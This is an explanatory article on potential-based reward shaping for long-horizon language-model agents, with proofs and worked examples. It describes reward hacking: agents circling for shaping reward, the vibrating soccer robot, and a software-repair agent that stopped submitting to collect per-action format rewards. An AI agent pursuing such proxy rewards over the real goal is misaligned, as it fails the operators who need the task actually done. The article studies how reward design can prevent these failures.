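# Potential-based reward shaping and subgoal rewards for language-model agents on long tasks

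## Why agents on long tasks are given rewards along the way

Reward shaping means giving a learning system extra rewards during training, on top of the reward for finishing its task, so that it learns faster. It belongs to reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program tries different actions, receives numerical rewards and shifts towards behaviour that received higher rewards. Researchers were already using shaping in the 1990s. More recently, developers have begun to train language models on tasks of dozens or hundreds of steps, such as repairing software or working through a website, and many give the model small rewards for reaching intermediate goals or for seeming closer to finishing.

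Extra reward can change what a system learns as well as how fast it learns. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that the best behaviour stays the same if the extra reward is the difference in a "potential" between successive states. The rewards that developers now give language-model agents do not always take that form.

### How a language model acts as an agent

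A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when software around it runs some of that text as commands and feeds back the results. Suppose an online shop's customers cannot pay. The operator, the person who sets the task, instructs a model to get payments working and gives it access to the shop's code and servers. The model writes a command, such as one to read the error log. The software runs the command and adds the log to the text so far, and the model produces its next command from that longer text. Each command is an action, and each returned text is an observation. The transcript is the instruction followed by the growing record of actions and observations. An episode is one attempt at the task, from the instruction to the last action or the step limit.

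*Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop of this kind for software repair. A parser turns the model's text into shell commands and file edits, an isolated container executes them, and a "submit" action packages the changed code and ends the episode. The web agent in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) acts by clicking, typing and scrolling, and observes the page's code and a screenshot.

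Strictly, the state is the agent's whole situation, including things the model never sees, such as the contents of a database on the server. Wang and colleagues use the current page and the list of past actions in its place, and most work on language agents makes a similar substitution. As a result, two different states can look identical in the transcript.

### What reinforcement learning adjusts

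A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For a language-model agent the policy is the model itself, and training changes the model's parameters so that some actions become more probable and others less. What training tries to raise is the expected return, the sum of rewards over an episode with later rewards scaled down:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the first action, r₂ the reward after the second, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much a reward one step later is worth now. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at the 64th step is worth about 0.53 at the first. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that developers commonly set γ to 1 for language models, because episodes have finite length and so the sum of rewards stays finite.

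A high return does not by itself show that an action was good. On an easy task almost every episode ends well, including those with foolish steps in them. Training algorithms therefore work with the advantage: the expected return after taking a given action in a given state, minus the expected return from that state when the policy picks the action as it usually does. In symbols,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

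where Q(s, a) is the expected return after action a in state s and V(s), the value of the state, is the policy's average. Training raises the probability of actions with positive advantage and lowers it for the rest, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Nobody knows Q and V exactly, so the algorithm has to estimate them. One way is to train a second model, the critic, to predict the return from a state. GRPO, a popular method, does without a critic and compares several attempts at the same task with each other.

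### Why one reward at the end teaches slowly

The simplest reward for an agent is an outcome reward, which is zero at every intermediate step and gives a single score at the end of the episode. Researchers call such rewards sparse. They are attractive because designers need only check the result, without deciding how the agent should reach it. Their weakness is that one score carries little information about a long episode. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the subject, reports that agent episodes run from 10 to more than 100 turns, and that in one software-repair setup they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

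Attempts at the same task often all get the same return. Before training, Gemma3-12B, the small open model that Wang and colleagues used, solved 6.4% of its web tasks. If a model has a 6.4% chance of solving a particular task, eight independent attempts will all fail about 59% of the time. Every attempt then has a return of zero, and the algorithm can't learn anything by comparing them.

Even when some attempts succeed, the algorithm still has to determine which actions were responsible, which is called the credit assignment problem. Zhang points out that if every action in an episode shares the episode's score, one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. These errors average out over enough episodes, since good actions appear in successful attempts slightly more often than bad ones do, but this can take many episodes. If one early action raises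 the chance of success from 0.30 to 0.35, it takes roughly 700 episodes with the action and 700 without it before the expected difference is twice its standard error, and a long episode contains dozens of such actions.

Outcome rewards are still useful. Zhang describes the shared score as a crude approximation that works on shorter tasks, and the first wave of models that reason through mathematics learned from it. The approximation gets worse as tasks get longer. *From Outcomes to Steps*, published in October 2026, still lists converting whole-episode outcomes into reliable credit for single actions as a central challenge, especially for decisions made long before the episode ends.

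### What designers add

One response is to keep the final outcome as the only reward but divide it more carefully among the agent's turns. In *Self-Credit* (2026), for instance, the model summarizes its own work and cites the turns it identifies as critical. The method then compares the cited actions across successful and failed attempts and strengthens the learning signal at those turns.

Shaping adds new reward, usually in one of two forms for language-model agents. A subgoal bonus gives a fixed reward when the agent meets an intermediate condition, such as opening the right page or getting a program to compile. A progress estimate is a score, from a trained model or a judge, of how close an unfinished episode is to completion, and the designer rewards the agent as the score rises.

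Wang and colleagues use subgoals to estimate an agent's progress. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes a list of subgoals for each task and checks which ones the agent has reached. The researchers use those checks to train another model that gives every state a progress score between 0 and 1, and they reward the agent at each step based on the change in that score. They wanted rewards along the way because agents often got stuck midway, typically in a loop of repeated actions. This accounted for between 42% and 49% of failures among the untrained and partly trained models whose failures they sorted. With an outcome reward, such an attempt gets the same score as one that went wrong at the first click.

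With subgoal rewards, Gemma3-12B's score on the benchmark, a set of realistic web tasks, rose from 6.4% to 43.0%. The subgoals don't account for all of that gain, because an earlier training method, WebRL, had already brought an open model to 38.4%.

### The end state, the outcome reward and the shaping reward

The operator's end state is that customers can pay again, and the outcome reward measures whether they can. For the shop, it might be an automated test purchase at the end of the episode, worth 1 if the payment goes through and 0 if it fails. Sun and colleagues run an evaluation script on the repaired code, while Wang and colleagues have a language model judge whether the agent reached the goal. Any of these measurements can be wrong. For example, the test purchase may go through with one brand of card while another brand still fails.

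A shaping reward expresses the designer's belief about what tends to happen on the way to success. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes the classical arrangement, in which the shaping reward may speed up learning but the result is still judged by the original objective. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, draw the same distinction between ends, which people want for their own sake, and means, which they want for what they lead to. Designers reward means because frequent rewards teach useful behaviour sooner.

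An agent can go wrong in two ways. It can earn the outcome reward without bringing about the intended end state, because the reward measures that state poorly, or it can collect shaping reward at the expense of the outcome reward. The theorem of Ng and colleagues protects only against the second. If the test purchase is a poor test of the end state, even a perfect potential will not improve it.

### The bicycle that went in circles

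The classic warning about shaping comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998). The agent had to keep a simulated bicycle upright while riding it to a goal. At first, Randløv and Alstrøm gave the agent a reward for steering towards the goal, with no penalty for steering away from it. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a passage quoted in Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). (Marklund and colleagues put the goal at the centre of the circles.) On each lap, the agent earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost none while heading away. Randløv and Alstrøm observed that their reward function was rewarding the circling, and they later solved the task.

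Klassen's slides illustrate the problem with a short line of positions. Each ordinary move earns −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction. A step forward then earns 2 and a step back earns −1, so an agent moving back and forth gains 1 point every two moves. Going straight from the far end to the goal earns 106 points, 6 from the first three steps and 100 from the last. Without discounting or a step limit, moving back and forth eventually earns more.

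The same thing has happened in later systems. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat-racing game in which designers rewarded the agent for hitting targets along the course. According to Marklund and colleagues, the agent learned to circle through the same targets without ever finishing a lap.

Language-model agents can fail in a similar way. Sun and colleagues trained their software-repair agent on the plain sum of its rewards. It received 10 points for a working repair and 0.1 for each correctly formatted action, and lost 2 for ending without a submission. Before this training, the agent reached a submission on 47.6% of its tasks, though it solved only 0.2%. After 100 training steps, it reached a submission on 1.4%. The researchers attribute this collapse to the mismatch between the 10-point reward, which the agent could almost never earn, and the small rewards,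 which it could collect at every turn.

### Two ways to repair the shop

The running example is the shop with the broken payments, and its numbers are invented. The outcome reward is 1 if the test purchase succeeds at the end of the episode and 0 otherwise. For simplicity, we assume the test purchase measures the end state correctly. The designer has also written a checklist of three subgoals: "bug reproduced", "patch written" and "tests pass". A patch is a code change meant to remove the fault.

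After reproducing the failed payment, the agent can either roll back the faulty release or follow the checklist, write a patch and run the shop's tests. Rolling back restores the previous version of the shop's software. This is more direct, but it fails if the cause lies elsewhere, for instance in a database change that the rollback does not undo. If the agent writes a patch instead, the tests may pass while real payments still fail, because the tests cover only the cases that someone thought of.

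| Route | What the agent does | Subgoals ticked | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Reproduces the bug, then rolls back the faulty release | 1 of 3 ("bug reproduced") | 0.6 |
| Checklist | Reproduces the bug, writes a patch, gets the tests to pass | 3 of 3 | 0.3 |

With the outcome reward alone and γ = 1, each route's expected return is its probability of success. A policy that takes each route half the time has an expected return of 0.45, so choosing the direct route has an advantage of +0.15 and choosing the checklist route has an advantage of −0.15. Training on those advantages would move the agent towards the rollback.

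Completing a real checklist can also differ from succeeding at the task, though less starkly than in the shop. When Wang and colleagues compared their generated subgoals with final results, about 79% of the episodes in which the agent completed every subgoal had succeeded. Only about 60% of successful episodes had every subgoal completed. In the other 40%, the agent reached the goal without completing the whole list. The subgoals were good predictors overall, since episodes with more completed subgoals succeeded more often. In the shop, episodes with more completed subgoals succeed less often, which can happen when a checklist describes one way of doing a job and a better way exists.

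## Why a difference of potentials leaves the best policy unchanged

The shop's designer wants the checklist to help the agent learn sooner, but not to make the agent prefer the patch to the rollback because the patch ticks more boxes. Ng and colleagues worked out which extra rewards can never cause such a switch, in any task. Their method starts with a potential, Φ, which gives every state a number. The number could be the share of the checklist completed so far, or minus the distance to a goal. A step from state s to state s′ then earns

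F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the ordinary reward. The agent earns nothing for simply having reached a state with a high potential. It earns the change, and if it later falls back, it pays the change.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a task in reinforcement learning. It has sets of states and actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and the discount factor γ. In the simplest case, the task never ends, γ is less than 1, and Φ is bounded. Ng and colleagues proved that if the shaping reward has the form above, every policy that is optimal with shaping is also optimal without it, and vice versa. This property, called policy invariance, holds for any function Φ of the state, even a badly chosen one.

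To see why, take any path s₀, s₁, s₂, s₃ that the agent might follow. Over the first three steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)].

The first step contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these two terms cancel. The terms in Φ(s₂) cancel in the same way, which leaves γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After T steps the sum is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

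*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares this with potential energy in physics, where the energy needed to move between two points depends only on the points, not the route.

As T grows, γᵀ shrinks towards zero. Since Φ is bounded, the first term vanishes, and the shaping rewards along the endless path sum to exactly −Φ(s₀). A policy's expected return is an average over the paths it might produce, so every policy's expected return from s₀ also changes by −Φ(s₀). The agent can't influence where it starts, so this change is the same for every policy and alters neither the ranking of the policies nor the gaps between their returns. Nearly optimal policies therefore remain nearly optimal, and a policy that was within 0.01 of the best return is still within 0.01 of it.

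### Advantages stay the same

The same cancellation settles what happens to the advantages that training works with. Every path that enters Q(s, a) or V(s) begins at s, so shaping lowers both by Φ(s):

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

The advantage is the action value Q(s, a) minus the state value V(s). Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from both, so Φ(s) cancels and A′(s, a) = A(s, a). Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove these identities for every policy.

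They hold for the optimal policy as well, and there is a second way to show it, which Klassen's slides reproduce from the 1999 paper. The optimal Q-values, Q*, satisfy the Bellman equation: an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. In symbols, with E for the average over possible next states,

Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)],

where the maximum runs over the next actions a′. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and on the right add γΦ(s′) outside the maximum and take Φ(s′) away inside it:

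Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. The Bellman equation of a discounted problem has only one solution, so the optimal Q-values of the shaped task must be Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). The best action in each state is the one with the highest Q-value, and subtracting the same Φ(s) from the value of every action in that state doesn't change which one is highest.

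In the shop, let Φ be the share of the checklist completed, and let it return to zero when the episode ends. At the fork the agent has reproduced the bug, so Φ = 1/3. Shaping lowers the expected return of the direct route from 0.6 to about 0.27 and that of the checklist route from 0.3 to about −0.03, so their average falls from 0.45 to about 0.12. The advantages are still +0.15 and −0.15. The agent that writes the patch collects positive shaping reward for completing two more checklist items, but it loses all of that reward when Φ returns to zero at the end.

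### Three states in a loop

Suppose an agent can walk from A to B to C and back to A. The potentials of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2, and γ = 0.9. The last column shows what happens if the designer keeps the same rewards for the steps from A to B and B to C but removes the penalty for returning from C to A.

| Step | Difference of potentials | Bonus for upward steps only |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
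| B to C | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C to A | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2.0 | 0 |
| One lap from A, discounted | 0.9 + 0.72 − 1.62 = 0 | 0.9 + 0.72 = 1.62 |
| Endless laps from A | 0 | about 5.98 |

Two of the three steps earn positive reward in both columns. Suppose A also has an exit to a goal worth 5. With the one-sided bonus, an agent that maximizes its return should ignore the exit and walk in circles forever. With the difference of potentials, each full circle earns a total of zero, so the agent should take the exit.

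With discounting, a lap can have a positive total, depending on the level of the potentials. Subtracting 2 from all three, for example, makes them −2, −1 and 0 and adds 0.2 to the reward for every step. The steps now earn 1.1, 1.0 and −1.8, and a lap from A is worth about +0.54. Endless laps earn 2 in total shaping reward, which is −Φ(A), but every other endless path from A earns the same, including one that goes straight to the goal and stays there. The agent therefore gains nothing extra by circling.

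### In what sense no other form is safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an added reward is not a difference of potentials, there is some task in which adding it changes which policies are optimal. Jenner and colleagues' work shows why. Any bounded reward that gives the same total on all endless paths from the same start must be a difference of potentials, so any other bounded reward gives different totals on at least two such paths. If a task has the agent choose between those two paths and the ordinary reward is equal on both, either choice is optimal without the added reward, but only one is optimal with it.

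The 1999 proof allowed for the possibility that any action might lead from any state to any other, as if the designer knew nothing about how the world responds. Most designers know something about how it responds. For example, they may know that a robot can't jump across a maze even if they don't know where its walls are. Jenner and colleagues proved that the converse still holds with this kind of partial knowledge. They assume only that where two next states are possible, the agent might have a separate action for reaching each.

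Other rewards can also be harmless in a particular task. For a single, fully known task, Skalse and colleagues describe the complete set of rewards that keep the same optimal policies, and it is much larger than the set of potential differences. Suppose the shop's designer pays an extra 0.1 for rolling back the release. This bonus isn't a difference of potentials, but it is harmless here because it raises the better route from 0.6 to 0.7 and leaves the other at 0.3. In a second shop, where the patch works with probability 0.65, the same bonus would make rolling back look better than the patch, at 0.7, when it is actually worse. To know that the bonus is safe, the designer must already know which route is better, and so has little need to train an agent to find out.

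### When a penalty ties the agent to a reference model

Developers often train language models with a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. At each step it subtracts λ log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) from the reward, where π is the policy in training, π_ref is the reference model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

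The optimal policy then no longer takes the best action every time. It mixes actions according to a softmax, a formula that turns scores into probabilities:

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ_b π_ref(b|s) exp(Q(s, b)/λ)

The Q in this formula accounts for future penalties, so its Bellman equation replaces the maximum over next actions with a smoother average, λ log Σ_b π_ref(b|s′) exp(Q(s′, b)/λ). Lowering every Q(s′, b) by Φ(s′) multiplies each term in the sum by exp(−Φ(s′)/λ), which lowers the average by Φ(s′), just as it lowered the maximum. The rest of the earlier argument still applies, so shaping again lowers Q(s, a) by Φ(s). This multiplies every term in the softmax's numerator and denominator by exp(−Φ(s)/λ), which cancels.

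Skalse and colleagues prove this for a bonus that keeps the agent's choices random, which is equivalent to using a reference policy that gives every action equal probability. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) proves it for any reference policy that gives every action some probability.

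In the shop example, suppose the reference model rolls back 20% of the time and writes a patch 80% of the time, λ is 0.2, and the fork is the only decision that matters. The softmax weights are 0.2 × exp(0.6/0.2) ≈ 4.02 for the rollback and 0.8 × exp(0.3/0.2) ≈ 3.59 for the patch, so the optimal policy rolls back about 53% of the time. With Φ = 1/3, both weights shrink by the same factor, to about 0.76 and 0.68, so the optimal policy still rolls back about 53% of the time.

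Other changes to the reward can alter the optimal policy under the penalty even if they wouldn't without it. The extra 0.1 for a rollback, which was harmless in this shop, now raises the share of rollbacks from 53% to about 65%, because the softmax depends on how much better an action is, not only on which action is best. Even multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, which never matters without a penalty, changes the optimal policy here, as *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out. Doubling the outcome reward without changing λ raises the share of rollbacks to about 83%.

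*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to language models, with each token as an action and the text so far as the state. An agent's transcript also contains observations, which the agent can't predict with certainty, but the potentials still cancel along every path. A designer can therefore compute Φ from the transcript, as long as the same transcript always gets the same number.

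### Flags on a grid

Shaping by potentials therefore leaves the best policy unchanged, but whether it helps is an empirical question. Ng and colleagues tested this on a simulated grid, where the agent started in one corner and had to reach the opposite one. It lost 1 point per step, and each attempted move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. They set the potential of each state to minus the number of moves to the goal, divided by 0.8 to allow for moves that go astray. This is a rough estimate of V*, the best achievable return from each state.

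If Φ exactly equals V*, the optimal value function of the original task, every state in the shaped task has an optimal value of zero. The best action then earns an average immediate reward of zero and every worse action earns less, so the agent only needs to look one step ahead. This is the reason for designing Φ to imitate V*.

A harder version of the grid comes closer to an agent's checklist. The agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Ng and colleagues used the potential

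Φ(s) = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5,

where n is the number of subgoals reached so far and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal. The 0.5 places the agent halfway along its current leg. If t were 50, the potential would start at −45 and rise by 10 with each flag, to −5 after the fourth. There is no discounting in this task, so collecting the right flag earns 10 and every other step before the goal earns no shaping reward at all. The state includes a record of the flags already collected, so touching the same flag again earns nothing.

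*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) reports that shaping made the agent learn the series of goals faster. However, the world was small, and its designers could make a decent estimate of V* from distances and simple arithmetic, whereas nobody has such a formula for repairing a shop.

Ng and colleagues also used the theorem to trace some well-known failures, including Randløv and Alstrøm's circling bicycle, to rewards that were not differences of potentials. Forbes and colleagues mention another example from the 1999 paper, a soccer robot that earned reward for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate. With a potential of 1 while the robot touches the ball and 0 otherwise, each touch would earn γ and each loss of contact would subtract 1, so vibrating would gain nothing. The same remedy works for Klassen's line of positions.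 Each step back now loses the 3 points that a step forward earned, so an agent that moves back and forth loses 2 points every two moves, which is the ordinary penalty for moving.

### Shaping as a head start

If shaping leaves the best policy and all the advantages alone, it's fair to wonder how it can speed up learning. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gave an answer for Q-learning, a classic algorithm that keeps a table with an estimated Q-value for every state and action. After each step, Q-learning moves one entry a fraction of the way towards a better estimate. The size of the move depends on the error

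r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where r is the reward just received.

Wiewiora compared two learners given the same experience. One receives shaping rewards. The other receives none, but starts from the same table of Q-values with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. On the first step, both learners' errors contain γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the first because of its reward and the second because of its starting values. The errors are equal, so both tables change by the same amount, and by induction this holds at every later step. The tables therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state. Any learner that chooses actions by comparing the Q-values within a state, as nearly all do, will behave identically in both cases.

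For a learner that stores its values in a table, a fixed potential amounts to a first guess at those values, which the designer could have written into the table before training. This equivalence extends to related algorithms that learn values step by step, but not to potentials that change during training. It also doesn't show how to build the potential into a system without a table. Wiewiora thought shaping might still help where states are continuous and a table is impossible.

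A language model has no table of Q-values, and developers mostly train it with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023) proves that, for these methods, potential-based shaping leaves the expected update unchanged and can make individual updates noisier. We would expect the first result because shaping leaves the advantages unchanged. Any gain in speed has to come from better estimates of those advantages.

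### A safe potential can still be a bad one

The theorem allows a first guess to be wrong by any amount. Suppose Q-learning corrects a tenth of the error at each visit and one entry starts 100 too low. Even if every update aims at the right value, the entry needs 66 visits to come within 0.1 of it. A worse potential can make the wait arbitrarily long. Exploration can slow down even more. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that if the starting values are too low, the time an agent needs to find the goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Policy invariance still holds, but it is of little benefit to an operator whose training budget runs out before the agent learns the best policy.

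Even the ideal potential, V*, can fail in practice. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) gave a Q-learning agent V* as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid. When all table entries started at 1 or at −1, the agent did not learn the route within 100,000 steps. When they started at 0, it learned quickly but took a long time to settle, and when they started at 0.01, it settled too. At 1, every untried action looks better than the best action the agent has tried, so it keeps trying everything. At −1, the first mediocre action it tries looks better than all the untried ones, so it tends to stick with that action.

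Müller and Kudenko then added a constant to the potential of every state except those that end an episode, where the potential has to stay at zero. As in the loop, this changes the reward by a fixed amount, which they call b, on every step that does not end the episode, and it does not change the optimal policy. They tested this on two standard control problems using a deep Q-network, which estimates Q-values with a neural network instead of a table, and averaged ten training runs for each setting.

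In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and loses 1 point per step. The potential was the car's speed. Of the shifts tested, only b = 0 and b = 1 gave policies that solved the task reliably, and b = 1, which exactly cancels the step penalty, gave the best. In Cart Pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns 1 point per step. Shifts of zero or below helped it learn faster and better than it did without shaping, while shifts above zero left its performance close to zero.

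With γ = 0.99, a shift of b = 1 lowers the potential of every ordinary state by 100, so the agent receives about 100 points at once when the pole falls. An agent that kept the pole up forever would receive the same total, after discounting, at 1 point per step, so the optimal policy doesn't change. But an untrained network has no estimate of those future rewards. Its starting values in these experiments lay mostly between −1 and 1, so the much larger immediate reward probably draws the agent towards letting the pole fall.

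These experiments used small problems, and both learners chose actions by comparing estimated Q-values. A critic trained alongside a language model also starts with poor estimates of the return, so a potential shifted by a poorly chosen constant could disrupt training in a similar way. GRPO has no critic, and therefore no initial value estimates that the potential could fail to match, so these experiments are weak evidence about how a constant shift would affect it.

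## What must hold at the end of an episode, at a change of subgoal and as the estimate changes

The shaping rewards cancel only if they add the potential of each state the agent passes through when it arrives and subtract the same number when it leaves. The basic proof also assumed a task that never ends. But when an agent repairs a shop, its episodes end, it moves from one subgoal to the next, and its progress scores may come from a model that developers retrain as the agent learns. At any of these points, part of a potential can fail to cancel, and the agent then receives the remainder, positive or negative, like any other reward.

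### What the agent keeps when an episode ends

Over N steps, as before, the shaping rewards add up to γᴺΦ(end) − Φ(start). In an endless task the first term vanishes, but here it remains, and the agent's actions affect it. Designers often multiply shaping rewards by a weight, α, to set their strength. With γ = 1, the return of an episode is then

outcome + α[Φ(end) − Φ(start)].

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which the potential of the final state, Φ(end), changes the best policy. An agent in a state with potential 0 chooses between two goals. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent receives 1,000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second, so the first becomes the better choice whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting the potential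 of the final state to zero prevents this.

In the shop, the potential is the share of the checklist completed, which starts at 0. The table gives each route's expected return with α = 1 and γ = 1.

| Potential of the final state | Direct route | Checklist route |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping at all | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Zero | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 1 if payments work, otherwise 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Share of the checklist completed | 0.93 | 1.3 |

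In the last row, a failed patch ends with a potential of 1 because the tests pass, while a successful rollback ends with 1/3. The checklist route's final potential exceeds the direct route's by 2/3, but its success probability is 0.3 lower, so it looks better when α is above 0.45.

A final potential that is 1 exactly on true success avoids this harm, because it only multiplies the outcome reward by 1 + α. Under a KL penalty, that still shifts the optimal mix of actions, just as doubling the outcome reward did. A judge's opinion of success is a less reliable substitute. If the judge approves 90% of successes and 10% of failures on every route, the ranking stays the same, since the better route still gets more approvals. But if passing tests lead the judge to approve 80% of failed patches on the checklist route, the average final potential is 0.83 on that route and 0.58 on the direct route,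 and the ranking reverses once α exceeds 1.2.

Grześ also shows that with γ = 1, the potential at the end of an episode can be any constant, not only zero, if it is the same for every ending. With discounting, a constant C adds γᴺC to the return of an episode that ends after N steps, so the amount depends on when the episode ends. If C = 1 and γ = 0.99, ending after 10 steps instead of 60 earns an extra 0.36, which is more than the difference between the shop's two routes.

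Müller and Kudenko point out that when an episode stops at a step limit, its last state also needs a potential of zero, even if that state is not itself terminal. Otherwise an agent that runs out of steps with two of three items ticked keeps 2/3 of a point. The same state can have its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

An exception applies to algorithms that add the critic's prediction of what would have followed a cut-off instead of treating the cut-off as an ending. A critic trained on shaped rewards predicts a return that is already lower by Φ, so the cut-off state should keep its ordinary potential, which cancels this reduction.

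Omitting the shaping reward on the last step does not remove the leftover. Grześ had suggested omitting that reward in earlier work and explains in the 2017 paper that doing so only moves the leftover back one step, to γᴺ⁻¹ times the potential of the second-to-last state. In the shop, an agent that completed the checklist and then submitted would still keep its full point.

With a final potential of zero, the shaping reward on the last action cancels all the potential the agent has accumulated. This can mislead an untrained agent, as the large final reward in Cart Pole probably did. For Q-learning with starting values of zero and an outcome reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, Müller and Kudenko derive that potentials should lie between 0 and 1, so that a first success raises the estimated value of finishing and a first failure lowers it. If the shop's designer instead raised the potential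 by 1 for each checklist item, a successful submission after all three items would earn 1 − 3 = −2 on that step, and an untrained agent would at first learn to avoid submitting.

### When the discount is missing

A designer might reasonably write the shaping reward as the plain change in score, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). With γ = 1, that is the correct form. With γ below 1, it differs from the correct form by one term:

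Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

The extra term (1 − γ)Φ(s′) rewards the agent at every step for being in a state with high potential. Grześ notes that a plain difference in potential is not safe in general, because a designer would have to tune it to each task's transition probabilities.

Suppose γ = 0.99 and the shop's agent has a patch and passing tests, so Φ = 1, but only a 0.3 chance of success if it submits. The final potential is correctly set to zero, so submitting earns 0.3 − 1 = −0.7 on average. Rereading a file leaves Φ unchanged and earns nothing, so without a step limit the agent should never submit. With 50 actions left, it should waste 49 and submit on the last, because discounting shrinks the expected loss to about 0.43. Under the correct form, which discounts the next potential, each wasted step earns −0.01, and the agent should submit immediately.

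Waiting delays both the outcome reward and the final subtraction of the potential, so it is better than submitting only when the potential is higher than the expected outcome reward. The missing discount therefore causes harm when the progress score overestimates the agent's chance of success. An agent with a 0.9 chance of success and a score of 0.8 would still do best to submit at once.

A developer might also make the opposite mistake, training a language model with γ = 1 but copying a shaping formula from older code that still contains 0.99. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) states that the shaping reward must use the learner's discount. The mismatch reduces the reward at each step by 0.01Φ(s′), which gives the agent an incentive to finish quickly once Φ is high. Thirty more steps of checking at Φ = 1 would lower the return by 0.3. If those checks raised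 the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.5, they would be worth making, but the shaped return would fall by 0.1.

### When the agent moves to the next subgoal

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) describes an agent that works through a plan one subgoal at a time. A language model writes the plan and then rates, from 0 to 1, how close the current state is to completing the current subgoal. The potential Φ(s, g) is this rating multiplied by a constant c, so it depends on the subgoal g as well as the state s. A separate check determines when the agent has completed a subgoal and should move on to the next.

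Their algorithm computes the shaping reward before it runs that check. On the step that completes a subgoal, both terms therefore use the old subgoal:

γΦ(s′, old) − Φ(s, old).

The next step begins in the same state s′, but by then the subgoal has changed, so the agent pays Φ(s′, new). The two terms for s′ don't cancel. The agent keeps

Φ(s′, old) − Φ(s′, new),

discounted to the time of the switch. At that moment the old subgoal should have a rating near 1, and the new one usually has a rating near 0. The leftover is then a completion bonus of about c for every subgoal the agent finishes and leaves behind.

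To remove it, the arrival term has to use the subgoal that the agent will pursue next:

γΦ(s′, new) − Φ(s, old).

In code, this means updating the subgoal before computing the arrival potential. The invariance proof by Hounwanou and colleagues treats the state and subgoal as one combined state, as such a proof must.

Suppose the shop's three checklist items are successive subgoals, with c = 1, γ = 1 and a final potential of zero, and each rating jumps from 0 to 1 on completion. The direct route (the rollback) has one switch, after "bug reproduced", and its expected return rises to 1.6. The checklist route (the patch) has two switches, and its expected return rises to 2.3. Its third subgoal has no successor, so the agent loses that point at the end. Any c above 0.3 gives the patch a higher expected return than the rollback.

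The total bonus also grows with the length of the plan. Hounwanou and colleagues had Qwen-2.5, an open language model with 14 billion parameters, write plans for 20 tasks in a simple grid world. Its plans averaged 8 subgoals, compared with about 3.6 in the plans people wrote for the same tasks. With c = 1, a plan with eight subgoals has seven switches and can earn up to seven points of bonus, while the outcome reward is one.

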